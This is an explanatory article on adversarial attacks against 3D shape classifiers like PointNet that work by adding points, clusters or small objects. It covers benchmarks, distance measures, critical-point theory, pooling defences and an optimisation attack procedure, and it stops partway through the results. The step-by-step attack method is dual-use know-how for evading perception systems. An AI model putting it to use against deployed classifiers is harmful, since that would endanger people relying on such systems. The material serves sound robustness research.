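# Fooling shape-based object classifiers by adding harmless-looking geometry

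## What is a shape-based classifier, and what counts as fooling it?

A shape-based classifier is a program that assigns an object to a category, such as bottle, chair or vase, using only its geometry and not its colour, texture or lettering. Engineers use these programs in driverless cars, robots and augmented reality, where a laser scanner or depth camera supplies the geometry. A similar program can sort design files that weren't made from scans, such as those people send to 3D printers.

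Like photograph classifiers, these programs make mistakes, and an attacker can cause those mistakes deliberately. One way is to leave the object unchanged and add something on or near it, such as a few stray points, a small ball, or a second object. The program might then label a bottle as a vase, even though the whole bottle is still there.

### How a shape reaches the classifier

Most 3D model files store a mesh, which describes a surface as a set of connected triangles. Some classifiers work directly on the triangles. Others need the mesh converted to another form, and three forms are common.

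A point cloud is a set of 3D coordinates sampled from an object's surface. The points don't lie on a grid, and their order doesn't matter. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, an early and much-used study of attacks on these classifiers, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) took 1,024 points from each object and rescaled them to fit a ball of radius 1. This rescaling removes information about size, so an airplane and a cup come out at nearly the same scale, as Saeid, Salarpour and MohajerAnsari (2025) observe in *Enhancing 3D Point Cloud Classification with ModelNet-R and Point-SkipNet*.

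A voxel grid divides space into small cubes and marks each one full or empty. *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) used a 30 × 30 × 30 grid, which has 27,000 cells, about as many as the pixels in a 165 × 165 image. At that resolution, a thin chair rung is one cell thick or missing.

Rendered views are pictures of the object from one or more directions, which an ordinary image classifier then classifies. Saeid and colleagues share the common view that voxels use a lot of memory and lose fine detail, that flat projections can omit 3D information, and that methods that work directly on points now dominate.

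Whatever form the shape comes in, the classifier must reduce it to a list of features. A designer can choose in advance which measurements to use. For example, the spherical harmonic descriptor turns a shape into 544 numbers that do not change when the shape rotates, while the light field descriptor compares silhouettes from many directions and uses 4,700 numbers. A neural network can instead learn its features from labelled examples. Wu and colleagues fed all three kinds of feature to the same simple classifier and measured its accuracy on 40 categories. It reached 68.23% with the spherical harmonic descriptor, 75.47% with the light field descriptor and 77.32% with the learned features.

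The gap has not closed since, though it was never enormous. Saeid and colleagues list Point-NN, a method with no learned parameters at all, at 81.8%, and PointNet, a neural network that reads point clouds directly, at 89.2%. (The 2014 scores average over categories and these do not, so the two pairs should not be mixed.)

Attackers can fool more than learned classifiers, because any fixed measurement becomes a poor guide once somebody optimises against it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attacker may also fool a hand-written classifier that uses no statistics, and that camouflage fools people.

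### ModelNet40

The scores above, and most of those in the research on attacks, come from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn models in 40 categories. Researchers normally use 9,843 of the models for training and 2,468 for testing. The largest category has 989 models and the smallest has 84. *ModelNet40-E* (2025) still treats ModelNet40 as the standard benchmark.

Wu and colleagues built the collection by downloading models from public websites and paying online workers to check the labels. They then deleted by hand whatever did not belong to the object, such as a floor, a thumbnail picture, or a person standing next to it, so that each file would contain only one object. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (2019) describes the resulting data as "complete, well-segmented, and noise-free". A classifier trained on ModelNet40 has therefore been trained on almost no examples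 of a chair with something irrelevant beside it, which is what an attacker creates by adding geometry.

The labels are less clean than the shapes. Saeid and colleagues found a range hood labelled "vase", along with many nearly flat objects. The most confused categories are vases, plants and flower pots. *ExpPoint-MAE* (2023) shows a trained classifier mistaking flower pots for both of the others, and attributes this to overlap between the categories, since a potted plant could be labelled either "plant" or "flower pot". In their cleaned version of the collection, Saeid and colleagues use "vase" for an empty pot and "flower pot" for a pot with a plant, which moved 72 of the original 169 flower pots to "vase".

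Adding geometry to an object can change its correct label. If someone adds a plant to an empty vase, a classifier that switches from "vase" to "flower pot" has made no mistake, although a careless experimenter would score the switch as a successful attack.

### The vocabulary of attack

The terms come from computer security, and the US standards institute, NIST, has standardized them. NIST (2025) uses "evasion" for attacks that change an input to an already trained classifier so that the classifier misjudges it. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning.

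A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "toilet" for a chair, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most its outputs, which may be a confidence score for each category or only the final label. NIST regards white-box attacks as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as more practical. A black-box attacker can also build the input against a substitute classifier and then try it on the real one. If the input fools the real classifier too, the attack is said to transfer.

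Two easily confused numbers summarise the outcome of an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a wrong answer the attacker wanted. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 chairs correctly, but only 30 after an attacker adds something to each. Robust accuracy is then 30%. If the attack is untargeted, so that any wrong answer counts, the success rate is 70% of all the chairs, or 67% of the 90 that were originally labelled correctly, since 60 of those are now wrong. If the attacker wanted "toilet" and got it 20 times, the targeted success rate is only 20%, but robust accuracy is still 30%, so a low targeted rate doesn't show that the classifier withstands the attack.

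Measuring an attack's success also means subtracting the errors the classifier makes on unaltered objects. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack," in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an input that the classifier gets wrong anyway. PointNet is 89.2% accurate, so this works on roughly one object in nine.

### The original shape plus something else

What sets added geometry apart from other forms of evasion is a condition that fits on one line. Call the original cloud x and the set of added points z. The attacked input is

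x′ = x ∪ z

so that a cloud of n points becomes one of n + k, and every one of the original n is still in its place. Xiang and colleagues state the attack in this form and forbid the attacker to remove points. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, sort attacks on point clouds into those that add points, those that shift them and those that drop them. Only the adding kind satisfies the condition. Moving a single point by a hair's breadth breaks it.

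The condition is exact for a list of points but looser in other forms. In a voxel grid, an addition can fill empty cells but never empty a full one, so containment still holds. It may not hold in a rendered view, because a ball in front of a bottle hides part of the bottle. Resampling and rescaling can also change the numbers that reach the classifier, even though the original object is intact in the file. If the software draws 1,024 fresh points from the combined surface and the addition makes up a tenth of the area, about 100 points that would have landed on the chair land on the addition instead. If the software rescales the shape to fit a ball of fixed size, an addition that sticks out far enough causes everything to shrink, including the chair.

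Summarising the condition as "the object is unchanged" is ambiguous. It can mean that the surface is the same, that the object still does its job, or that people would still give it the same name. A chair can be unchanged in one of these senses but not in another.

| Change to the chair | Original surface all there? | Can someone sit on it? | Do people still call it a chair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball fixed under the seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
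| Crate bolted on top of the seat | Yes, though partly covered | No | Probably |
| Large wheel fitted to each side | Yes | Yes | No, a wheelchair |
| One millimetre planed off each leg | No | Yes | Yes |

Containment guarantees only the first of these properties. Which one matters depends on the attacker's purpose, which the mathematics does not specify. Experiments on ModelNet40 cannot test function, because its objects are digital models that nobody can physically use. For the name, researchers usually assume that the starting object's label still applies, and the standard formula for robustness, as Gilmer and colleagues write it, includes this assumption. The assumption is harmless when the added geometry is a small ball under a chair's seat, but it is false when a plant is added to a vase.

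### Unnoticed or merely unremarkable

People tend to assume that a "hidden" attack makes a change too small to see. Much of the early research assumed this too, and in their 2018 paper, Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticize that assumption. They ask what rules a real attacker would have to follow, and distinguish several.

Under the strictest rule, the attacker is given an input and may make only changes that no human could detect. A looser rule allows any change that preserves the content, so a photograph of a particular person may be heavily altered but must still clearly show that person. Under the "non-suspicious" rule, the attacker may build any input from scratch, provided a person would take it for a real one. Spammers and malware authors have a different constraint, since the message or program must still deliver its payload. Some attackers, such as a thief alone with a stolen phone,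 face no limit on the input.

The authors then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers are on the pirate's side. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The authors grant that being harder to notice often helps an attacker, but they could think of no case where it was strictly required. They were writing in 2018, and their failure to find an example doesn't prove that none exists. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, also notes in the paper that work on tiny changes remains useful as basic research into how neural networks behave.

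Added geometry can be imperceptible, meaning that a person comparing the object with the original wouldn't notice the change, or benign-looking, meaning that a person who sees the object without the original wouldn't find it suspicious. A ball attached to a bottle is easy to see, so the relevant test is whether it looks suspicious. NIST includes both kinds when it mentions objects in an image that are "imperceptible or innocuous to humans" and still cause an error.

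Xiang and colleagues pursued both aims. They scattered single points close to the surface, hoping that people would not notice them. Separately, they added one to three compact shapes, either balls or miniature airplanes, which people would certainly notice. They argue that an onlooker may take the airplanes for ordinary nearby objects, such as small drones hovering around the victim. This guess is reasonable in some places, but for the airplanes they measured only distance and success rate, not how onlookers reacted.

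A defence against small changes to an image can fail when the attacker may make changes of any size, as long as the object stays recognisable. In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues took the defence that was then the best against tiny changes to images of handwritten digits. They altered only the background, leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched. The changes were obvious and any reader could still name the digit, but the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

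### Two distances, and what they miss

Researchers nevertheless need a number for how much an attack has changed a shape, if only to have something to minimise. For attacks that shift points they can pair each old point with its new position and add up the differences. An added point has no old position, so the pairing fails. The usual substitutes are the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances, which Xiang and colleagues use in one-sided form. Let S be the original cloud and S′ the attacked one. For every point y of S′, find the nearest point of S and square the gap:

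d(y) = min over x in S of ‖x − y‖²

The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values over all y in S′, and the Chamfer distance is their average. Since S′ contains S, every original point has a value of zero, so only the added points contribute.

A very sparse chair seat might have four points, at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If an attacker adds points at (0, 0, 0.1) and (1, 1, 0.3), each is nearest to the corner directly beneath it, at distances of 0.1 and 0.3. The squared distances are 0.01 and 0.09.

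Hausdorff = max(0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.09) = 0.09

Chamfer = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 6 ≈ 0.0167

If the same seat is described with 1,024 points instead of four, and the two added points are still 0.1 and 0.3 from their nearest neighbours, the Hausdorff distance stays at 0.09. The Chamfer distance drops to 0.10 / 1,026, or about 0.0001, because the average now includes 1,024 zeros. The choice of measure therefore affects which points an attacker adds. When Xiang and colleagues minimised the Hausdorff distance, their method added 88 points on average, none of them very far out. When they minimised the Chamfer distance, it added 51, with more obvious outliers, because one distant point raises the average much less than the maximum.

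The direction of measurement also matters. When an attack only adds points, the distance from each original point to the nearest point of the attacked cloud is always zero, because every original point is still there. Xiang and colleagues drop that half of the measurement for this reason. The Hausdorff formula printed in the survey by Naderi and Bajić takes its maximum over the original points, so it would return zero for any pure addition, however large, although the sentence explaining the formula describes the correct direction.

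Neither the Hausdorff nor the Chamfer distance measures how suspicious a change looks. For example, a bottle 30 centimetres tall might be rescaled to the unit ball and sampled at 1,024 points, so that one unit is about 15 centimetres. If an attacker scatters 100 points around it, each 0.05 units (under a centimetre) from the surface, the Hausdorff distance is 0.0025 and the Chamfer distance is about 0.0002. If the attacker instead adds a drinking glass beside the bottle, also made of 100 points, between 0.5 and 0.9 units away, the Hausdorff distance is 0.81, more than 300 times as large, and the Chamfer distance is at least 100 times as large. Yet the scattered points look more suspicious, because they resemble a bad scan or a damaged file, while a glass beside a bottle is an ordinary sight.

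Gilmer and colleagues make the same objection to the norms that researchers use for images. Pictures equally far from an original by the same norm can look very different to a person, and shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel counts as a large change even though hardly anyone would notice it. They add that detection depends on how long the observer has and whether the observer is motivated to look. With geometry, it also depends on where the added object appears. Nobody would remark on the glass in a scan of a kitchen, but it would look odd in a print file that is supposed to contain one bottle.

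## Why can an addition change the answer when the object is still there?

A person who sees a chair with a ball under the seat ignores the ball and still calls the object a chair. A typical shape-based classifier has no step for ignoring the ball. The ball's geometry goes into the same list of features as the chair's, so the ball can change the predicted category.

Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet, a network simple enough to follow by hand. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) assumes that each input holds one object, either taken directly from a 3D model or already cut out of a scene by other software. The classifier therefore does not separate an object from its surroundings.

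### From points to a category

The order of the points carries no information, so the network has to give the same answer for any order. Qi and colleagues tried several ways to achieve this on ModelNet40. Sorting the points and feeding them to an ordinary network gave 45.0% accuracy. A recurrent network, which reads the points one after another, reached 78.5%. Taking a maximum across the points worked best, at 87.1%, and became the core of PointNet.

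1. A small network, h, converts each point's three coordinates into K numbers, called features. K is normally 1,024. Every point goes through the same h, and goes through it alone, so a point's features don't depend on the rest of the cloud.
2. For each of the K features, PointNet keeps the largest value that any point has. Computer scientists call this max pooling. For a cloud S the result is u(S) = max over x in S of h(x), a single list of K numbers that summarises the whole shape.
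3. A final network, γ, turns those K numbers into a score for each category, and the highest score decides the answer.

Qi and colleagues also plotted where in space individual features take high values. Each feature responds to its own region, and the regions vary in shape and are scattered around the space. A feature is therefore something like a detector for material in its region, and the final network works from which detectors responded and how strongly.

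The proof that PointNet can approximate any continuous function of a point set takes the same idea to an extreme. It divides space into small cells and gives each cell a feature that registers whether any point is inside. One extra point in an empty cell would change the summary, however many points the original object had. Trained networks use their features more efficiently than this, but a single extra point can still affect them in the same way.

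The full PointNet also has two alignment networks. One computes a 3 × 3 matrix from the cloud and multiplies every point by it, and the other does the same to the features with a 64 × 64 matrix. They raise accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2% but complicate the theory that follows.

### Critical points and the upper-bound shape

Qi and colleagues prove a theorem about the basic three-step network. For any cloud S there is a set of points C, contained in S, and a larger set N, which contains S, such that

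f(T) = f(S) whenever C ⊆ T ⊆ N, and C has at most K points.

Here f is the whole classifier, so f(T) = f(S) means the two clouds get identical scores in every category. C is the set of critical points and N is the upper-bound shape.

The proof starts by choosing, for each of the K features, one point of S with the largest value of that feature. These points form C, which therefore has at most K points. As long as they remain in the cloud, no pooled value can fall. N consists of every position in space where all K features are at or below the pooled values of S, so adding points there cannot raise any pooled value. If C stays in the cloud and points are added only in N, the final network receives the same input and gives the same output.

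When an attacker only adds points, the critical points are all still there, so half of the condition is met automatically. The scores don't change if all the new points lie inside the upper-bound shape, however many there are. If even one lies outside, at least one pooled value goes up, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the answer stays the same.

Qi and colleagues go further than their proof when they say the theorem means that extra noise points are "not likely to change the output of our network". How likely a stray point is to matter depends on how much of the surrounding space the upper-bound shape fills, and the theorem sets no minimum. A network whose upper-bound shape closely followed the surface of every object would satisfy the theorem and still react to almost any addition.

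*Deep Declarative Networks* (2019) shows how little protection a classifier can have against stray points. It reports an experiment in which a version of PointNet was trained on clean ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, then tested on clouds with some points replaced by random ones from the surrounding unit ball. Replacing 1% of the points, or about 20, lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 32.6%. The missing points can't account for this, because Qi and colleagues found that deleting a random half of a cloud lowers PointNet's accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. The stray points must have caused the drop, even though they were placed at random and not chosen to fool the classifier.

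Qi and colleagues do report more than 80% accuracy with 20% outliers when the network is trained with outliers. The two results are compatible because a network can learn to give less weight to features that random points often activate, but training on clean models doesn't encourage this.

The alignment networks weaken the guarantee further. Each contains its own max pooling across the whole cloud, which the theorem leaves out. A new point that is harmless in the main network could still change an alignment matrix, which would change the features of every original point. For the full PointNet, a new point is certain to be harmless only if it also leaves the pooled values in both alignment networks unchanged. This is a deduction from the architecture rather than a measured effect.

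Other researchers have questioned whether critical points make PointNet robust. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, counted them in 1,000 ModelNet test objects with 2,048 points each and typically found 450 to 500, about a quarter of the cloud. They argue that such a set may provide robustness in theory but is a weakness in practice, because it tells an attacker which points matter. Deleting 25% of the points at random lowered PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 82.5% to 79.4%, while deleting the same share by working through the critical points lowered it to 17.9%. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) also reports successful attacks based on critical points. These percentages don't measure how often additions succeed, but they show how badly a test with random changes can overestimate resistance to deliberately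 chosen ones.

The thickness of the upper-bound shape varies with training. *Self-Supervised Learning with Multi-View Rendering for 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (2022) compares several ways of pre-training a network and finds that one of them gives a visibly thicker shape. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that this might make the network more robust to changes in the points. A thicker shape contains more positions where an added point has no effect, but it does not limit the effect of a point added outside it.

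### A bottle that becomes a vase

A toy classifier with three features and two categories shows how a change in the pooled values becomes a wrong answer. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a bottle has four points with these features:

(0.9, 0.1, 0.0), (0.4, 0.2, 0.0), (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), (0.7, 0.1, 0.0)

The largest values are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and they come from three different points, which are the critical points. The fourth point could disappear without any effect. Call the pooled values f1, f2 and f3, and let the final network compute

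bottle score = 2f1

vase score = f1 + 2f2 + 2f3

The bottle score is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the vase score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.5, so the classifier correctly outputs "bottle". The table shows the result of adding one point without moving the original four.

| Features of the added point | Pooled features | Bottle score | Vase score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.8 | 1.5 | Bottle |
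| (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.8 | 1.5 | Bottle |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.8 | 1.7 | Bottle |
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.8 | 2.1 | Vase |

A point with features (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) is inside the upper-bound shape, so adding it changes nothing, even though its first feature is high. Raising the second feature to 0.3 moves the point outside the shape and increases the vase score, but the answer doesn't change until the second feature passes 0.35. At 0.5, the vase score reaches 2.1 and the classifier outputs "vase".

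The added point alone would not look much like a vase, scoring only 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.3 in that category. The combined cloud scores 2.1 because the bottle raises the first feature, which also counts toward the vase score, from 0.1 to 0.9. Max pooling does not record which object each value came from, so the bottle's own geometry contributes to the wrong answer.

The bottle score stays at 1.8 throughout, and the answer changes because the vase score rises above it. No score in this toy example can fall when points are added, because the pooled values can't fall and every weight is positive. In a real PointNet, the final layers can have negative weights, so added points can lower the correct category's score as well as raise a wrong one.

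Max pooling also affects the search for a real position with the right features. A point that doesn't supply the largest value of any feature has no influence on the output, so moving it slightly usually changes nothing. Liu, Yu and Su (2019) note in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* that the gradient, which an attacker uses to decide which way to move a point, is zero for such points.

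### Fewer points for the original object

In the cases so far, the original points have reached the network unchanged. When an attacker adds geometry to a mesh file, however, some of the sampled points fall on the addition instead of the original object.

Qi and colleagues draw 1,024 points from the triangles of a mesh in proportion to their area. Suppose someone places a box beside a chair that has three times its surface area. The box has 25% of the total area, so it gets about 256 points on average and the chair gets 768. The draw is random, so the actual split will usually differ from this by a dozen or so points. A rung with 2% of the chair's area would drop from about 20 points to about 15. These figures are calculated from the proportions and would be the same for any object that shared them.

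For PointNet, thinning the chair in this way should matter little. When Wicker and Kwiatkowska randomly deleted 25% of the points, which reproduces the thinning but not the added box, accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Other classifiers are more sensitive to missing points. Qi and colleagues compared PointNet with VoxNet, a network that uses a 32 × 32 × 32 voxel grid. When they filled the grid from the sampled points and dropped half of those points, VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet's fell by 3.7 percentage points.

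### A smaller object, off centre

Rescaling can do more than sampling, because it moves every original point. Take an object that spans −1 to 1 along one axis, and attach a rod that reaches out to 3. The combined shape spans −1 to 3. It is 4 units long and its middle is at 1. To refit it to a box from −1 to 1, the software subtracts 1 from each coordinate and divides by 2:

x′ = (x − 1) / 2

The object's ends were at −1 and 1 and are now at −1 and 0. The object is half as long as before, and if the software scales all three axes equally, it has an eighth of its former volume. Its centre has moved from 0 to −0.5. The rod fills the other half of the box.

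The shrinkage depends on how the software centres and scales the object. Qi and colleagues fit objects to a unit sphere, not a box. If a program centres the object on the average position of its points and then scales by the farthest point, adding a thin rod with few points leaves the original object near the middle. But if the rod's tip is about three times as far from the centre as any point on the original object, that object shrinks to about a third of its size.

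Either way, the critical-point theorem no longer applies, because it requires the original critical points to be at their original coordinates, and rescaling moves nearly all of them. The features respond to particular regions of space, so a chair that has shrunk into one half of the box activates different features, and the answer could change even if the rod itself is harmless.

Training doesn't prepare the network for this. During training, Qi and colleagues rotated each object about its vertical axis and jittered its points slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.02. They don't mention changing the object's size or position. In principle, the alignment network could learn to enlarge a shrunken object, since a 3 × 3 matrix can multiply all the coordinates by the same number. But it couldn't move the object back to the centre, because multiplying by such a matrix always leaves the origin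 where it is.

### Maximum, mean and median

Much of PointNet's sensitivity to single points comes from taking the maximum of each feature across all points. A designer could use the mean or median instead, since neither depends on the order of the points. Qi and colleagues tried the mean and got 83.8% accuracy on clean data, compared with 87.1% for the maximum.

With a mean, the influence of an addition depends on its share of the points. If n original points have a mean of m in some feature, and k added points have a mean of z, the new mean is

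m′ = (n × m + k × z) / (n + k)

Suppose a mean-pooling classifier averages the features of 1,024 points, gets the toy bottle's values, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), and computes the scores in the same way. Adding one point with features (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) raises the second average from 0.2 to about 0.2003, and the answer remains "bottle". Changing the answer to "vase" takes 280 copies of the point. If the addition is instead made in a mesh file, and 25% of the points in a fresh sample fall on it, the averages become (0.7, 0.275, 0.1). The bottle score drops to 1.4 and the vase score to 1.45, so the classifier answers "vase".

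The bottle score falls here because averaging the point features dilutes the original object. Taking the maximum avoids that dilution, but one added point can then have the same effect as 280 added points under averaging. Averaging also limits the effect of a single point only if feature values have an upper limit. One added point with a feature value of 1,000 would change the average of 1,024 points by almost 1.

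A median is harder to shift, because as long as the added points are fewer than the original ones, it stays between the lowest and highest original values, however extreme the additions are. It can still move within that range. If a quarter of all the points are additions with very high values, the new median is the value two-thirds of the way up the original ranking, which could be enough to change a close decision.

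*Deep Declarative Networks* provides the clearest measurements for random outliers. The authors trained each network without outliers, then replaced a share of the test points with outliers. They tested the maximum, the mean and several robust averages. The table includes one of these robust averages, the truncated quadratic. Its penalty for a value stops increasing once the value is more than a set distance from the estimate, so very distant values hardly affect the result.

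| Share of random outliers | Maximum | Mean | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.4% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| 1% | 32.6% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 83.9% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 79.6% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 32.9% | 57.9% |

The mean withstands moderate contamination but fails when half the points are outliers. *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode* (Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this by reporting that neither the mean nor the median reduces the effect of outliers, but that comparison used 50% outliers, a level at which the mean also does badly in the table.

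Scattered random points are a poor model of a second object. Mukhaimar and colleagues modeled one more closely by generating two small surfaces near each ModelNet40 object. When they added 200 points from these surfaces to 1,024 from the object, accuracy with max pooling fell to 61%, from 87% according to their table and 84% according to their text. Doubling the added points to 400 lowered it only to 57%. One would expect this small further drop with max pooling, since extra points in a region already occupied seldom raise any feature's maximum much.

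Their surfaces did less harm than the 1% of scattered outliers in the other experiment, although they had about ten times as many points. This is probably because scattered points reach many separate regions and activate many features, while a compact surface reaches only a few. The two groups trained their networks differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Mukhaimar and colleagues propose pooling by the mode, which takes the value around which most points cluster in each feature. The version that needs the least computation uses a histogram, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 78% with 200 added points and to 66% with 400. The truncated quadratic, which they treat as another way to find the mode, fell less, from 83% to 80% and 71%. They expect these methods to work as long as the outliers don't form a sharper peak than the object's own points. An attacker who knows the pooling rule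 could try to create such a peak, and Mukhaimar and colleagues don't test this with their generated surfaces.

The ranking is different again when an attacker chooses the changes. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, trained PointNet on attacked examples and then attacked it by moving points up to 0.05 along each axis. Robust accuracy was 16.1% with a maximum, 25.1% with a sum and 7.5% with a median, although the median had the best accuracy on unaltered clouds, 84.6%. The median's advantage depends on a majority of points being untouched, and this attack can move all of them. An attacker who only adds points leaves the original values alone, so the median's low score here isn't evidence that it is weak against additions. A sum is a fixed multiple of the mean when the number of points is fixed, but when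 points are added it also grows with their number.

The mean and the robust averages clearly outperform the maximum against random clutter. None of these experiments compares the pooling rules against additions whose positions an attacker has optimised, so we can't tell from them whether the same ranking would hold there.

### When points have neighbours

PointNet computes each point's features from its own coordinates alone. Later networks also use neighboring points, which helps them pick up local detail such as an edge or the curve of a handle. On clean ModelNet40 data, Mukhaimar and colleagues list accuracies of 91.8% for PointNet++ and 92.2% for DGCNN, both a little above PointNet's.

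PointNet++ picks a fixed number of centre points, groups the points near each centre, and runs a small PointNet on each group. It then repeats the process on the results. It picks the centres by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly takes the point farthest from all those already taken, so the centres spread over the object. An isolated addition is therefore very likely to become a centre, which leaves some part of the original object without one.

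DGCNN instead combines each point with a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. Suppose that number is 20, and five added points land closer to a point on a chair leg than its existing neighbours. Five original points then drop off its list of neighbours, so the features computed for it change even though the leg hasn't moved.

This undermines the argument behind the critical-point theorem. In the basic PointNet, the pooled values of a combined cloud are simply the larger of the two sets of values:

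u(x ∪ z) = max(u(x), u(z))

An addition can therefore never erase a feature of the original. But when features depend on neighbouring points, an addition may change the values that the original points produce, so the pooled values can fall as well as rise. A distant object is less likely to change these neighbourhoods than one touching the surface. It can still contribute high values of its own, because both networks also use max pooling to combine features.

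Grouping points into neighbourhoods can still help against some attacks. Liu and colleagues tested an attack that makes large changes to a few points. On ModelNet40, it fooled PointNet in 56.4% of attempts but PointNet++ in only 9.8%. They think PointNet++ can ignore large displacements because it groups points within small balls. An attack that could shift all the points succeeded slightly more often against PointNet++ (96.4%) than against PointNet (90.1%). Both attacks move existing points, so they give only indirect evidence about additions.

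Mukhaimar and colleagues tested the effect of neighbourhoods more directly by giving PointNet and DGCNN the same histogram pooling and adding 50% random outliers to the data. PointNet's accuracy fell from 84% to 69%, and DGCNN's from 84% to 39%. Since the pooling was the same, the main cause of the difference is probably the way DGCNN mixes neighbouring points before pooling. Two changes to DGCNN support this explanation. Its accuracy with outliers rose to 51% when each point could use only neighbours within a set radius, and to 70% when the network was cut to two neighbour-mixing layers. Accuracy on clean data was 85% in both cases.

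## How are effective additions found, and how often do they work?

Random points scattered around an object cause PointNet to make many errors. An attacker who knows the classifier's internals can do better by calculating how each score would change if an added point moved slightly, moving the point in the most useful direction, and repeating. Xiang and colleagues adapted this search to added geometry in 2018, and researchers were still using their version in 2025. Their success rates against the PointNet they had trained ranged from 54.6% with one small added airplane to 100% with scattered points. The same inputs rarely fooled other kinds of network.

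### Trading error against distance

The attacker wants a chosen wrong label, and also wants the added geometry to stay small or close to the object. The label itself is a poor guide for a search, because it stays "bottle" until it suddenly changes and gives no sign of progress before then. Xiang and colleagues therefore work with the category scores, and combine the two aims in one quantity to minimise:

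f(x′) + λ × D(x, x′)

D is a distance between the original cloud x and the attacked cloud x′, and λ is a weight. The term f measures how far the target category trails the leader:

f(x′) = max(0, best score among the other categories − score of the target category)

Once the target category leads, f is zero, and the search can improve the total only by reducing D.

The toy bottle scored 1.8 as a bottle and 1.5 as a vase, so f is 0.3 when the target is "vase". The added point raises the vase score to 2.1, which lowers f to 0. Suppose D is 0.04 for this point. If λ is 1, the total is 0.04 with the point and 0.3 without it, so the search adds it. If λ is 10, the total with the point rises to 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so the search leaves the bottle unchanged and the attack fails.

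The attack therefore fails if λ is too high, and the additions are more conspicuous than necessary if it is too low. For scattered points, Xiang and colleagues tried ten values of λ per attack, halving the range each time, and kept the successful result with the smallest distance.

### Where the search begins

An added point can go anywhere in space, but at most positions it supplies no feature's maximum, so its gradient is zero and gives the optimiser no direction in which to move it. Xiang and colleagues address this with a method they call "initialize-and-shift". They place copies of existing points on top of the originals, then let the optimiser move the copies while the originals stay fixed. A copy in the same place as its original changes no maximum, so the search starts from the unaltered scores. At the end they discard the copies that have barely moved, so the search determines how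 many points are added.

The added points start as copies of critical points. This helps because each copy ties for the maximum of at least one feature, so moving it slightly can raise that maximum.

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) starts from copies in the same way but also tries to use as few as possible. Each copy has a switch that includes it or leaves it out, and the search adjusts the switches along with the positions.

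Compact clusters need different starting positions, because copies spread over the whole object tend to get stuck near where they began and never gather into a ball. Xiang and colleagues take their starting positions from the target category instead. To make a bottle look like a vase to PointNet, they would proceed as follows.

1. Pick eight vases at random and find the critical points of each.
2. Keep the 32 most important critical points per vase, judging importance by how many features a point supplies the maximum for. This gives 256 points.
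3. Run DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups closely packed points and throws out isolated ones.
4. Keep the largest one, two or three groups, trim or pad each to 32 points, and put them at the same coordinates in the bottle's cloud.
5. Optimise the positions of the added points.

The bottle thus begins with extra material in the places PointNet uses to recognize vases. The number of sample vases matters, but it doesn't have to be exact. A single vase gives too few places to choose from, while a large number spreads the critical points so widely that no dense groups stand out. The step also seems to depend on all objects of a category facing the same way, as they do in the version of ModelNet40 that Xiang and colleagues used. If the vases pointed in random directions, their critical points would probably not cluster in the same places.

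For clusters, the quantity to minimise also includes size:

f(x′) + λ × sum over clusters of (width + 0.1 × distance from the object)

Width is the greatest distance between any two points in a cluster, and the distance from the object is the Chamfer distance. The researchers chose the factor of 0.1. A higher value would pull the clusters closer to the surface and put less emphasis on keeping them small.

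The third kind of addition is a recognisable object. Xiang and colleagues took an airplane from ModelNet40, shrank it to three-tenths of its size, sampled 64 points from it, and centred a copy on each of the largest groups from step 4. The optimiser could then move the airplane's points, but a penalty discouraged changes to its original shape. They left the airplane's orientation free because tilting it doesn't make it more suspicious.

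### How often PointNet gave the chosen answer

The experiment used the ten largest categories of ModelNet40: airplane, bed, bookshelf, bottle, chair, monitor, sofa, table, toilet and vase. Xiang and colleagues picked 25 test objects from each and tried to make the classifier label every object as each of the other nine categories. That makes 250 × 9 = 2,250 targeted white-box attacks, or 25 for each pairing of true and target category, such as bottle to vase.

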